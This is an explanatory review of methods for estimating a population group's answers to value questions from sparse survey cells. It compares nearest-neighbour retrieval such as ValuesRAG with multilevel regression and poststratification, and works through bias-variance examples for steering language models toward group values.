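# Estimating a population's values from sparse survey cells for model steering

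## Group value targets and the problem of thin survey cells

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text by predicting which words come next. Its answers to questions about religion, family or politics fit some people better than others. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for models that simulate social surveys, cites earlier findings that the answers tend to reflect well-educated people who are active online more than rural, low-income and elderly people. Steering means shifting a model's answers towards the values of a particular person or group. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using values as control signals for the model's behaviour.

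Steering a model towards a group's values requires a value target, which is an estimate of how the group's answers to a value question divide among the options. The steered model should divide its own answers in the same way. The World Values Survey, which puts one questionnaire to national samples around the world, asks people whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs "to be very careful in dealing with people". IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue, gives the counts for the United States in 2017. Of 2,596 respondents, 1,559 (60.1 per cent) chose "careful", 1,028 (39.6 per cent) chose "trusted" and nine gave no answer. These counts are not weighted to the population, but as an illustration they give a value target for American adults of roughly 60 per cent "careful" and 40 per cent "trusted".

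A target is P(y | x, g), the probability of answer y to question x in group g. In their review of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) define the aim as making the model's probability approximately equal to the human one. They add that the human probability is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of people.

There are four main ways to steer a model towards a target:

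- Prompting tells the model whom to imitate, for instance a group of Democrats.
- Retrieved text goes into the prompt alongside the question and gives the model survey material about the group or people like it.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the answer distributions of groups, as in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025).
- An activation intervention alters the numbers that pass between the model's layers until its answer probabilities approach the group's, as in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025).

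Prompting relies on what the model learned in training, so it can be done without a target, but a target is needed to check whether it worked.

### One person's answer and a group's answers

Predicting survey answers can mean two different tasks. In individual prediction, the model receives one person's demographic details and predicts which option that person chose. The usual score is accuracy, the share of people whose answers the model gets right. In group estimation, the model predicts how a whole group's answers are distributed. Lin and colleagues score individual predictions by accuracy and group estimates by a distance between distributions. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two tasks. It turns the answers of 94,728 World Values Survey respondents into more than 20 million examples, each pairing one person's demographics and a question with that person's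 answer, but it scores models on their distance from the human distribution.

On the trust question, predicting individuals' answers and matching the group's distribution can favour different models. If 60 per cent of a group answers "careful" and 40 per cent gives the other answer, a model that always answers "careful" is right about 60 per cent of individuals, and no rule that knows only the group can do better. But the model describes the group poorly, because it puts 100 per cent on an answer that 60 per cent of people gave, which misplaces 40 points of the distribution. A model that answers "careful" at random six times in ten matches the group exactly, yet its accuracy on individuals is only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Choosing between these models by individual accuracy would therefore select the wrong one for steering.

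Those 40 points are an example of distributional error, the distance between an estimated or simulated distribution of answers and the group's true one. The measure used here is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across all options. When the options are ordered, such as from "trust completely" to "do not trust at all", researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the misplaced answers would have to move.

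With more options, the majority answer can do even worse. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested five models on political, cross-national and book-preference questions and compared them with two simple baselines. Assigning all the probability to the group's true most popular answer gave an average total variation distance of about 0.71. Spreading it evenly over the options, which requires no knowledge of the group, gave 0.36.

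Real models lean towards the majority strategy. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three open-weight models' estimates of survey answers with World Values Survey data from 66 countries and regions. It took each model's estimates both from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, which determine its output, and from the percentages it writes when asked. The most likely answer was about equally accurate with both methods, scoring between 0.75 and 0.81 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. However, the letter probabilities were concentrated on too few options. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the human distribution, they scored 0.765 to 0.804, against 0.843 to 0.875 for the written percentages.

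Some targets leave out the distribution of answers. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used the Singapore part of the World Values Survey and set each subgroup's target as its single most common answer, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got right 57.4 per cent of the time. This target is the same whether a subgroup splits 51 to 49 or 95 to 5. It also leaves out people whose answers are atypical of their subgroup. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which used American election data among other sources, the hardest individuals to predict were often people whose reported vote ran counter to what their other attributes suggest. Nobody could expect a model to predict each of them individually, but a distribution can include them as part of the group.

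### How a survey runs out of people

A national target is comparatively easy to estimate because every respondent counts towards it, but it can hide large errors for individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent and 20 per cent choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the national total of 50 per cent right, but it is wrong by 60 points for each group. Steering a model towards the values of a specific group, such as older rural women, therefore requires a target for that group.

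Survey analysts define such groups by crossing demographic variables. A cell is one combination, for instance women aged 65 and over with primary education, a given religion and a low income. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Two sexes, 6 age bands, 4 education levels, 5 religions and 3 income bands make 2 × 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 720 cells. In countries of more than two million people, the World Values Survey requires an effective sample of 1,200, equivalent to 1,200 people drawn at random (very large and diverse countries need 1,500). A sample of 1,200 averages 1.67 people per cell.

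Random sampling would spread 1,200 respondents unevenly across 720 cells even if every cell held the same share of the population. Each respondent would miss a given cell with probability 719/720, so all 1,200 would miss it with probability (719/720)^1200, or about 0.19. Roughly 136 cells would then be empty and another 227 would hold a single person, so about half the cells would have at most one respondent.

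Real cells differ greatly in size, which leaves more of them empty. If two cells each have an expected 1.67 respondents, an average of 0.38 of them will be empty. If one instead has an expected three respondents and the other a third of a respondent, the average doubles to 0.77, because the smaller cell is now usually empty and the larger one was seldom empty even before it grew. The simulations in *Bayes-raking* (2019), a paper on survey weighting, show the effect in American census-type data. Five variables made 1,000 possible cells, 986 of which had anyone in them. Repeated samples of around 2,000 people left between 368 and 424 cells empty, where equal cell sizes and equal chances of selection would have left about 130. Some of the excess arose because the sampling gave different kinds of people different chances of selection.

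Merging categories can still leave most cells empty. For one comparison, *Kpop* (2021), another paper on weighting, cut age to three categories and income and education to four each, and dropped religion and church attendance. Even so, 60 per cent of the cells in its population data had nobody in a sample from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. With larger samples, analysts often divide the population into smaller geographic areas, which produces empty cells again. The tutorial *Introduction to MRP* crosses the 50 American states with age, gender, ethnicity and education to get 12,000 cells for a sample of 5,000, so at least 7,000 cells must be empty.

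Researchers who study steering have mostly dealt with this by leaving small cells out. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, kept pairs of attributes such as age and party only where at least 30 people answered. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) uses a threshold of 20. Tan and colleagues, with 2,012 respondents, also required 30, and their dataset shows how many groups are lost when two attributes are combined. Six age bands and seven religious categories give 42 possible pairs, of which 27 remain. Three ethnicities and the same seven religious categories give 21, of which eight remain. Some of the missing pairs hardly exist in Singapore, but others presumably do, and the test can't show how a model treats those people. A threshold is a sensible precaution when the survey figure has to serve as the truth, but it limits the tests to groups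 that the survey could already describe.

### Bias, variance and two meanings of "calibrated"

The direct estimate for a cell is the average answer of only the respondents in that cell. A cell is sparse if it has no respondents, or too few for the direct estimate to be usable.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people in a country answer "careful", that the true figure for one cell is 75 per cent, and that a survey reached two of the cell's members. The direct estimate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. It would average 75 over many repeated surveys, so it has no bias, the part of the error that stays the same from sample to sample. But it has high variance, the part that changes, and misses by 28 points on average. An analyst who ignored the two respondents and used the national 60 per cent would be wrong by about 15 points every time. That estimate is biased but has almost no variance, and on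 average it is closer to the truth. Any method that fills sparse cells accepts some bias from people outside the cell to reduce the variance within it. Whether this reduces the overall error depends on how much the cell differs from those people.

A sample of 30 respondents is still noisy. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 answers drawn from the true distribution differ from it by an average total variation of 0.115, about half the error of the best model they tested (0.226). They used this figure to judge models that write out 30 simulated answers, but the same calculation applies to 30 human respondents. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* similarly measures the distance between random samples of a group's respondents and the full group, which gives the lowest error one can reasonably expect from a model.

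A "better calibrated" target can mean one with low distributional error, where the estimated split is close to the real one, or one with correct interval coverage. Coverage is how often the truth falls inside the range a method reports with its estimate, such as 75 per cent give or take 10 points. A 95 per cent range should contain the truth in about 95 cases out of 100.

A method can pass one test and fail the other. A range from 0 to 100 per cent always contains the truth but is useless, while an estimate that is typically three points off, with a stated margin of one point, has low error but a misleading range. The direct estimate from two respondents fails both tests. When the two agree, which happens in 62.5 per cent of surveys of the invented cell, the textbook formula for a 95 per cent range gives a range of zero width, at 0 or 100 per cent. When they disagree, the range is so wide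 that it covers nearly every possible value. The "95 per cent" range therefore contains the truth in only 37.5 per cent of surveys. For steering, the width of the range matters as well as its centre, because a developer who knows that a target could be off by 20 points has no reason to tune a model to within two points of it.

### Two ways to fill a sparse cell

The nearest-neighbour approach compares the target group's demographic description with that of every survey respondent, picks the k most similar respondents (the designer sets k) and uses their values to estimate the group's. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) does this with written summaries of people's answers, which then go into the model's prompt. If the survey reached no woman over 65 with primary education and the target religion, the neighbours might be women ten years younger, or men who match on everything but sex. The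 approach needs no census and no statistical model of opinion, and it keeps each respondent's answers together, so their views on trust stay linked to their views on religion. The estimate depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Someone has to decide whether a ten-year gap in age counts for more than a difference in sex, and the right answer may change from one question to the next.

Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) uses the whole sample to help estimate each cell. The first step fits one statistical model to all respondents to estimate how answers vary with characteristics such as age, education and region. Each cell is then estimated by partial pooling, a compromise between the cell's own data and the model's prediction, with more weight on the prediction when the cell is small. *Introduction to MRP* describes a survey that reached only ten Hispanics, none of whom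 agreed with a statement about abortion coverage. An ordinary regression would estimate that no Hispanics agree, but the multilevel model pulls the estimate part of the way back towards the average for all ethnicities. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) points out that even cells with no respondents get an estimate, because the model can predict for any combination of categories. The second step, poststratification, averages the cell estimates, weighting each by the cell's share of the real population, usually taken from a census. A target for all rural women over 65 then reflects the actual mix of education and religion among them, rather than the mix among those who answered the survey. If the target is exactly one cell, there is nothing to average, so the estimate depends entirely on the regression.

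## Copying the most similar respondents: the method and its tests

ValuesRAG applies the nearest-neighbour approach to individual people. It steers a model with retrieved text (retrieval-augmented generation), and each document in its store describes one survey respondent.

### How ValuesRAG answers for one person

The store holds 97,221 respondents from the World Values Survey wave of 2017 to 2022, which asked 259 questions about values and 31 about demographics. Seo and colleagues set aside 52 of the value questions for a separate test and built respondent profiles from the other 207. A language model summarises each respondent's answers topic by topic, then condenses the summaries into one paragraph about that person's values. It also writes a paragraph about the person's demographics, such as country, age, education, social class and employment.

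To answer for a new person, the system writes the same kind of demographic paragraph and searches for respondents with similar ones. An embedding model converts each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then ranks all respondents by cosine similarity,

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when vectors a and b point in the same direction. It keeps the top 100. A second model, called a reranker, scores each of these candidates against the target's description. Reading two texts together takes longer than comparing vectors, which is why the reranker sees only 100 candidates. The three with the highest scores go into the prompt.

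The final prompt contains the target's demographics, the three profiles and the survey question. It asks the model to pick out the respondents who match the target most closely, infer from their values how the target would answer, and return the number of one option. The model can rely on one profile and ignore the other two, and it has to guess at anything the profiles leave out. In one of the paper's examples, the target is a 63-year-old Presbyterian man in the United States and the question is whether premarital sex is wrong. The first retrieved profile mentions family, civil rights, the environment and "faith amid diverse beliefs", but not sex outside marriage.

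### Accuracy on six regional surveys

Seo and colleagues tested the system on respondents to six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They cut each answer scale at its midpoint, so every answer became either "agree" or "disagree", and counted how often the model chose the same side as the real person. The table gives the average accuracy across the six surveys, where 1 means every answer was right.

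| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.4973 | 0.5113 |
| Five random examples | 0.5120 | 0.5149 |
| Demographic role | 0.5764 | 0.5653 |
| Role and random examples | 0.5721 | 0.5655 |
| ValuesRAG, 1 profile | 0.6078 | 0.5876 |
| ValuesRAG, 3 profiles | 0.6195 | 0.5977 |
| ValuesRAG, 5 profiles | 0.6174 | 0.5959 |
| ValuesRAG, 10 profiles | 0.6074 | 0.5924 |

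The fairest comparison is with the demographic role, because that prompt uses the same description of the target but no neighbours. Three profiles add 4.3 points with GPT-4o mini and 3.2 with Gemini. With GPT-4o mini, the first profile alone adds 3.1 points, and ten profiles do no better than one. Seo and colleagues attribute the decline from three profiles to ten to less relevant summaries. But with 97,221 respondents to choose from, the tenth-closest should usually be almost as similar to the target as the third, so the model may instead make poorer use of a longer prompt.

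These accuracies are low for questions with two possible answers. A coin toss would be right half the time, and always giving the more common answer to each question would do at least as well. GPT-4o mini with three profiles scored 0.5030 on the Latin American survey and 0.5387 on the Chinese one. Its average without steering was slightly worse than a coin toss, so the 12-point improvement from steering is measured from roughly chance level.

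Results on the 52 reserved questions suggest that closer neighbours would not help much. In that test, GPT-4o mini received a person's own values summary without the demographics. No neighbour's summary could be a better match, yet the model scored only 0.6894, compared with 0.6747 when given a demographic role. Either the summaries lose most of the useful detail or the model makes little use of it.

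A simpler method skips the language model and looks up what similar respondents answered. The ValuesRAG tests don't include this comparison, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four prompted models with such a lookup. It predicts the most common answer among real people in the same demographic cell, using a coarser cell, such as the whole country, where necessary. On 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries, the lookup predicted the exact answer for 38.8 per cent of people, compared with 27.7 per cent for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the models had retrieved profiles, so the result does not show that the lookup would outperform ValuesRAG. But both methods use the same kind of survey data, and the lookup takes far less computation.

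Chen and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which learns from all respondents at once, as the first step of MRP does. On ten questions about American attitudes, it was right for 62.2 per cent of people, compared with 58.9 per cent for the lookup. This is slight evidence that pooling works better than copying, though this test too concerned individuals' answers rather than group distributions.

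### Newer tests of retrieval

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024 and are now several generations old. In *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, an overlapping team (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reran ValuesRAG on a sample from the same six surveys with some newer and open-weight models. Its advantage over giving the model a demographic role was 0.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Qwen 2.5 and 8.8 with EXAONE 3.5.

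The paper's own system, OG-MAR, retrieves five respondents and has the model answer the question separately as each of them. The model also receives statements about how different values relate to one another. In another call, the model judges the five answers and their reasoning. Average accuracy rose to 0.6308 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.6317 with EXAONE 3.5, but only to 0.6007 with GPT-4o mini, where ValuesRAG had scored 0.5961. Five respondents worked best with all four models, and using ten reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The judging step always returns a single answer and considers the vote only when the leading options are nearly tied, although the five separate answers could serve as a rough distribution.

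Retrieval did worse when Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) tested it in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* They used a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict 16 answers for each of 189 of them, given only that person's demographics. The other 757 respondents supplied the evidence. The table shows the average error on a five-point scale for four of the seven methods.

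| Evidence in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| Pooled answer distributions | 0.993 |
| Five random respondents | 1.031 |
| None | 1.060 |
| Respondents with the most similar descriptions | 1.097 |

Using the most similar respondents thus gave worse results than using random ones or no evidence. The harm came from questions about daily routines. On questions about preparing for the hurricane, similar respondents did slightly better than no evidence (1.123 against 1.159). Wang and colleagues suggest that people with similar descriptions may differ on the traits that matter for the answer. The small number of stored respondents probably contributed, since the closest of 757 people will often be less similar than the closest of 97,221.

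In a second experiment in the same study, Wang and colleagues deleted some of the answers about hurricane preparation and had the model fill them in. This time they supplemented the pooled distributions with the five nearest respondents, chosen by selected demographics. Adding these neighbours reduced the average bias from 0.353 to 0.138 points on the five-point scale when answers were deleted at random, and from 0.500 to 0.379 when they were missing as a block for the most vulnerable respondents.

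Retrieval can search for similar questions instead of similar people. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared three language models with simple rules that fill in a missing answer from the person's answer to the most similar question. The models mostly did better, but their accuracy fell as fewer of the person's answers were available, and in one survey it fell to the level of the simple rules. This approach cannot help with an empty cell, which has no earlier answers to draw on.

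### From one person to a group target

ValuesRAG's accuracy scores cannot show whether it would produce a good value target. Cutting the scale in two discards most of the distribution, as Seo and colleagues partly acknowledge among their limitations. On a ten-point scale, a group split evenly between 5 and 6 looks the same as one split evenly between 1 and 10. The scoring also treats each person separately instead of comparing a group's predicted shares with its real ones, so it does not measure distributional error. The system gives no range, so interval coverage cannot be checked.

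One could estimate a distribution by counting the neighbours' answers instead of asking the model for an answer. With three neighbours, however, the share giving any one answer can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the search returned three random members of a group in which 75 per cent answer "careful", the estimate would be off by 21 percentage points on average. With ten such neighbours, it would still be off by 11. These figures exclude any error from neighbours who differ from the group. So k = 3, which gave the best accuracy on individuals, is a poor choice for estimating a distribution.

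The measure of similarity is a separate problem. ValuesRAG searches by demographics alone, so it returns the same three neighbours for every question. Its embedding model measures how similar two descriptions are as text, and was not trained to recognise which traits predict a given answer. In another of the paper's examples, the target is an unemployed 27-year-old Chinese man with a postgraduate education. The first two neighbours are also young, non-religious Chinese men, but both have jobs and neither has a postgraduate degree. Those differences probably matter more for views on unemployment benefits than for views on premarital sex.

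ValuesRAG also has no population weights. This doesn't matter when the target is one person, but for a group such as older rural women, the search returns the respondents with the most similar paragraphs, and their mix of religions, regions and incomes may differ from the group's. The tests didn't examine sparse cells either. Seo and colleagues report accuracy by survey, not by how closely the nearest respondents matched the target, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy declines as close matches become scarcer.

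### Nearest-neighbour imputation and sample matching

Survey statisticians copied answers from similar people long before language models existed. In nearest-neighbour imputation, an analyst fills a gap in one respondent's questionnaire with the answer of a similar respondent, known as the donor. In a common version, predictive mean matching, the analyst fits a regression that predicts the missing answer from the other variables, chooses a donor whose predicted answer is close to that of the person with the gap, and copies the donor's actual answer. Two people who differ in age or occupation can still match if those differences hardly affect the prediction. The analyst must fit a new regression for each question, so the best donors can change from one question to the next.

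Wang and colleagues included predictive mean matching among the statistical methods in their experiment with deleted answers. Its typical error (the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses) was higher than that of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. With random deletions, the error was 1.412 for matching and 1.141 for the forest; when the answers of vulnerable respondents were missing as a block, it was 1.671 and 1.496. In the block case, however, the forest's estimates were too low by an average of 0.631 points, while those from matching were too high by only 0.145.

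The better method depends on the purpose. Matching copies real answers, so it preserves the variation between people, which raises the error for individuals even when the overall distribution is right. For a group target, avoiding bias matters much more, which favours matching in this example. The evidence is weak, though, because the harder case includes only 72 vulnerable respondents and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the differences in error could be due to chance.

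Sample matching uses the same idea to make a whole sample resemble the population. Researchers had long used matching in observational studies before others proposed it for opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, according to a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2013). *Sample Matching*, a white paper by Rivers, the political scientist who founded the polling firm Polimetrix, presents it as a way to select representative samples from such panels and checks it against California's 2005 special election. The slides *How to Use the Internet for Election Surveys* explain the motivation. Dialling random telephone numbers is expensive and few people respond, whereas a large panel is readily available. Nobody knows each panellist's chance of having joined, but voter files and consumer databases contain a lot of information about both the panel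 and the population.

The method starts with a random sample of people from a high-quality source such as a census survey, which records their characteristics but not their opinions. For each of these target people, the analyst finds the most similar panellist and uses that panellist's answers. Each target person has only one neighbour, but there may be 1,500 target people, with characteristics in the same proportions as in the population. ValuesRAG instead uses several neighbours for a single description.

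An analyst could also use sample matching to build a value target. To estimate the values of older rural women, the analyst would draw several hundred such women from census records, match each to a survey respondent and count the answers. The census records would supply the population weights that ValuesRAG lacks, and the estimated shares could take many more than four values. The method is weakest when only a handful of respondents resemble these women, because the analyst must then either reuse them many times or accept poor matches.

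### Pew's comparison of matching and weighting

In the largest of these tests, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared matching with two other ways of correcting a sample. The study, done for the Pew Research Center, used more than 30,000 interviews from three online panels. The researchers drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and adjusted each one, repeating the process 1,000 times. They compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government and other surveys, covering subjects such as voting, volunteering, smoking and household income.

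Raking, the simplest method, adjusts respondents' weights until the sample agrees with the population on each chosen variable, such as sex and education. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to appear in the panel rather than the population, and gives more weight to under-represented kinds. Mercer and colleagues tested matching by pairing 1,500 people from a model of the American population with their most similar panellists, using each panellist at most once and discarding those left unmatched. They measured similarity with a random forest that gives more weight to traits on which the panel differs from the population. This measure improves on comparing texts, but the traits it weights most heavily may not be the ones that predict an answer.

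Before any adjustment, the estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The table shows the average bias after adjusting for both demographic and political variables.

| Method | 2,000 interviews | 8,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Matching needs a large pool of interviews. With 2,000 interviews to fill 1,500 places, it had to accept three-quarters of the panellists, however poor the match. It performed as well as raking at about 3,500 interviews and stopped improving at 5,500, where it was 0.3 points better. Raking the matched sample corrected most of the weakness at small sizes, reducing the bias at 2,000 interviews from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

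The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics cut the average bias by about 1.4 points. Adjusting for the wrong variables could make estimates worse. The panellists were better educated than the public but also poorer, so giving less weight to educated people corrected the education imbalance but made the sample even poorer, which increased errors on questions about personal finances. Nearest-neighbour profiles carry the same risk, because respondents can match a group on every listed trait and still differ from it on an unrecorded one.

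Results for subgroups are more relevant to sparse cells. Estimates for Hispanic Americans had the largest bias of any major group. With 3,500 interviews, the bias was 10.5 points after raking and 9.8 after a combination of matching, propensity weighting and raking. As the pool grew from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews, the bias for Hispanics fell from 10.2 to 9.0 points and was still falling, while the bias for other groups fell by at most 0.4 points. Mercer and colleagues conclude that the matches for Hispanics remained poor even with 8,000 people to choose from, a pool several times the size of a typical national survey.

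The study also shows that a stated range can understate the error. With 8,000 interviews, raking gave an average margin of error of ±0.5 points, but the average bias was 6.3 points. A larger sample shrinks the margin but not the bias, so for many of the benchmarks it makes the range less likely to contain the true value. Any range calculated only from the spread of neighbours' answers would have the same flaw.

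Mercer and colleagues left MRP out of their tests because it needs a separate model for every question, and they wanted one set of weights for a whole survey. A blog reply, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), accepts most of their findings but argues that methods such as MRP can improve accuracy by letting analysts adjust for more variables. Each extra variable makes matching harder, because fewer respondents are similar in every respect. A multilevel regression does not need a close match, because it can estimate differences by age from one set of respondents and differences by religion from another.

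## Theory: the error of an estimate for a small cell

Neither a regression nor a set of neighbours will describe a small cell exactly, so the useful comparison is how far off each is likely to be. Statisticians usually measure this by mean squared error, which is the difference between the estimate and the truth, squared and averaged over all the samples that a survey might have drawn. It has two parts:

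mean squared error = variance + bias².

The square root of the mean squared error is the typical error, measured in percentage points when the estimate is a percentage. It is a little larger than the average miss because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

### Three formulas

Let θ be the true share of a cell's members who answer "careful" to the trust question. If that answer counts as 1 and any other as 0, one person's answer has variance s² = θ(1 − θ), which is 0.24 if θ is 60 per cent.

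The direct estimate averages the answers of the cell's n respondents. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. If the respondents are a random sample of the cell, there is no bias, and the mean squared error is

s²/n.

A nearest-neighbour estimate averages the answers of k other people. These people belong to groups with true shares of their own, so the estimate centres on the mean of those shares rather than on θ. Calling the difference b, the error is

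s²/k + b².

The first term, which *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) derives for neighbour averages in general, falls as k rises. The second tends to grow, because each additional neighbour resembles the target less than the one before, but it can also shrink, because neighbours' errors can cancel out. For example, if the true share is 75 per cent, the closest respondent comes from a group at 70 and the next from a group at 80, the bias is five points with one neighbour and zero with two. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) uses neighbour averages to show that the textbook rule can fail when the target is not one of the people in the data. An analyst cannot calculate b, because it depends on the unknown θ, so methods for choosing k, such as the one in *Minimum discrepancy principle strategy for choosing k in k-NN regression* (2020), must assess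 the bias indirectly from the data.

Partial pooling combines the cell's own average, ȳ, with a model's prediction, m:

estimate = w·ȳ + (1 − w)·m.

Let t be the typical gap between a cell's true value and the model's prediction. If the prediction's error is unrelated to the sampling error in ȳ, the estimate has a mean squared error of

w²·s²/n + (1 − w)²·t².

This is smallest when

w = t² / (t² + s²/n).

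The cell's own data therefore get more weight when the cell is large or the predictions are poor. Substituting this w into the error gives (1 − w)·t², which equals w·s²/n. Since w lies between 0 and 1, the pooled estimate has a smaller error than either the prediction or the estimate from the cell's data alone.

*Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) reviews the statistical work behind this formula. A "small area" can be a county or a combination of age and sex. The standard version is the Fay–Herriot model, from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot's 1979 paper estimating income per head for American places with fewer than 1,000 people. They pulled each place's sample average towards a regression prediction, by an amount that depended on how noisy that average was. Their estimates had smaller errors on average than either the sample averages or the averages of the surrounding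 counties.

### A worked example

Suppose a cell has four respondents, an answer variance of 0.24 and a typical prediction gap of 8 points (t = 0.08). Suppose also that the neighbours come from outside the cell and have a bias of 8 points (b = 0.08), however many there are. Setting b equal to t gives both methods outside information of the same quality.

| Estimator | Variance | Squared bias | Typical error |
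|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, n = 4 | 0.0600 | 0 | 24 points |
| Neighbours, k = 3 | 0.0800 | 0.0064 | 29 points |
| Neighbours, k = 25 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 | 13 points |
| Neighbours, k = 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0064 | 9 points |
| Partial pooling, w ≈ 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.0052 | 7.6 points |

An estimate from three neighbours, the number that worked best in ValuesRAG, has a larger error than one from the four people in the cell, almost entirely because of variance. With 100 neighbours, nearly all the variance is gone and most of the remaining error is bias.

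Assuming a fixed bias makes large values of k look better than they are. If the bias grows with the square root of k and reaches 8 points at k = 100, the error is 10.6 points with 25 neighbours, falls to a minimum of 8.9 at about 61, and rises to 16 with 400. An analyst would want to choose k near that minimum, but finding it requires knowing the bias b.

Partial pooling has a slightly smaller error than 100 neighbours, mostly because the calculation assumes that the model's prediction has no sampling error, while the neighbours' average has a sampling variance of 0.0024. Without that variance, the neighbours would be off by 8 points, the same as the prediction on its own. The cell's four respondents account for the remaining improvement, from 8 points to 7.6. With k = 100, neighbours would have a smaller error than partial pooling if their bias were below 5.8 points instead of 8. With fewer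 than 42 neighbours, they could not do better in this example, because their variance alone exceeds the mean squared error of partial pooling.

The next table keeps the same s² and t and changes the number of respondents in the cell.

| Respondents in cell | Weight on own data | Direct error | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none available | 8.0 points |
| 1 | 0.03 | 49 points | 7.9 points |
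| 4 | 0.10 | 24 points | 7.6 points |
| 30 | 0.44 | 8.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 0.73 | 4.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

For an empty cell, the estimate is the model's prediction and its error is t. The first few respondents reduce this error only slightly. The cell's own average gets half the weight when the cell has s²/t² respondents, or about 38 here, so pooling would still considerably improve the estimate for a cell that just passes the threshold of 30 used in several steering studies.

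### The multilevel logistic model

The Fay–Herriot model starts from cell averages. MRP usually starts from individual answers and, for a question with two options, fits a multilevel logistic regression. Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues, in *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, give the usual form. For a person with probability p of answering "careful", it might be

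log(p / (1 − p)) = α₀ + α(sex) + α(age) + α(education) + α(region) + α(cell).

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 at 50 per cent and about 0.4 at 60 per cent. This scale keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose the baseline α₀ is 0.4, and that being a woman adds 0.1, being 65 or over adds 0.5 and having only primary education adds 0.3. The model can then make a prediction for women aged 65 or over with only primary education, even if the survey reached none of them. Ignoring region and cell, their sum is 1.3, which converts to 79 per cent.

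What makes the model multilevel is a second set of equations. For each trait with several categories, the effects come from a normal distribution:

α(trait) ~ normal(0, σ(trait)).

The model estimates a separate σ for each trait from the answers. If regions differ by no more than sampling noise would produce, σ(region) is small and the model pulls all the regional effects towards zero. If they differ a lot, it changes the effects little. The effect for a region with few respondents moves further towards zero than the effect for one with many, for the same reason that w is smaller in a small cell.

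The last term, α(cell), allows a cell to differ from the sum of its traits. Its σ has the same role as t, but on the log-odds scale, where a gap of 8 points around 60 per cent is about 0.33. A model without this term, or without any interactions between traits, gives a cell's own respondents no special weight, so the cell's estimate stays at the sum of the general effects however many people the cell contains. Pitts and colleagues describe interactions as an optional extension, so an estimate labelled MRP may or may not pool at the level of the cell. The formula for w is exact only for averages with normal errors, and holds approximately for a logistic model. Questions with more than two options need a multi-category version of the model, or a separate regression for each option.

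### When the prediction is also an estimate

A real model has to learn its coefficients from the same survey, which adds an error that the worked example leaves out. Datta and Ghosh give a formula for it when all cells are the same size. Writing V for s²/n, M for the number of cells and p for the number of regression coefficients, the mean squared error of an average cell is

(1 − w)·t² + (1 − w)·V·p/M + 2·(1 − w)·V/M.

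The first term is the error when the prediction is known. The second comes from estimating the coefficients, and the third from estimating t. With ten coefficients and 100 cells of four respondents each, the typical error rises from 7.6 points to 11. With 1,000 such cells, it is 8.0.

Pooling therefore needs a reasonably large survey, though not a large cell. With only 400 respondents, its error exceeds the 9 points for 100 neighbours. But 9 points is probably too low for a survey this small, because 100 neighbours would be a quarter of the sample and their bias would probably be well above 8 points.

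Poor predictors increase the error more. Pitts and colleagues warn that MRP performs well only if the model includes the important predictors of the answer. If the available traits explain so little that t is 15 points instead of 8, the pooled error for four respondents is 13 points, even if the coefficients are known. A larger survey would not help much, because t measures the variation that the traits don't explain.

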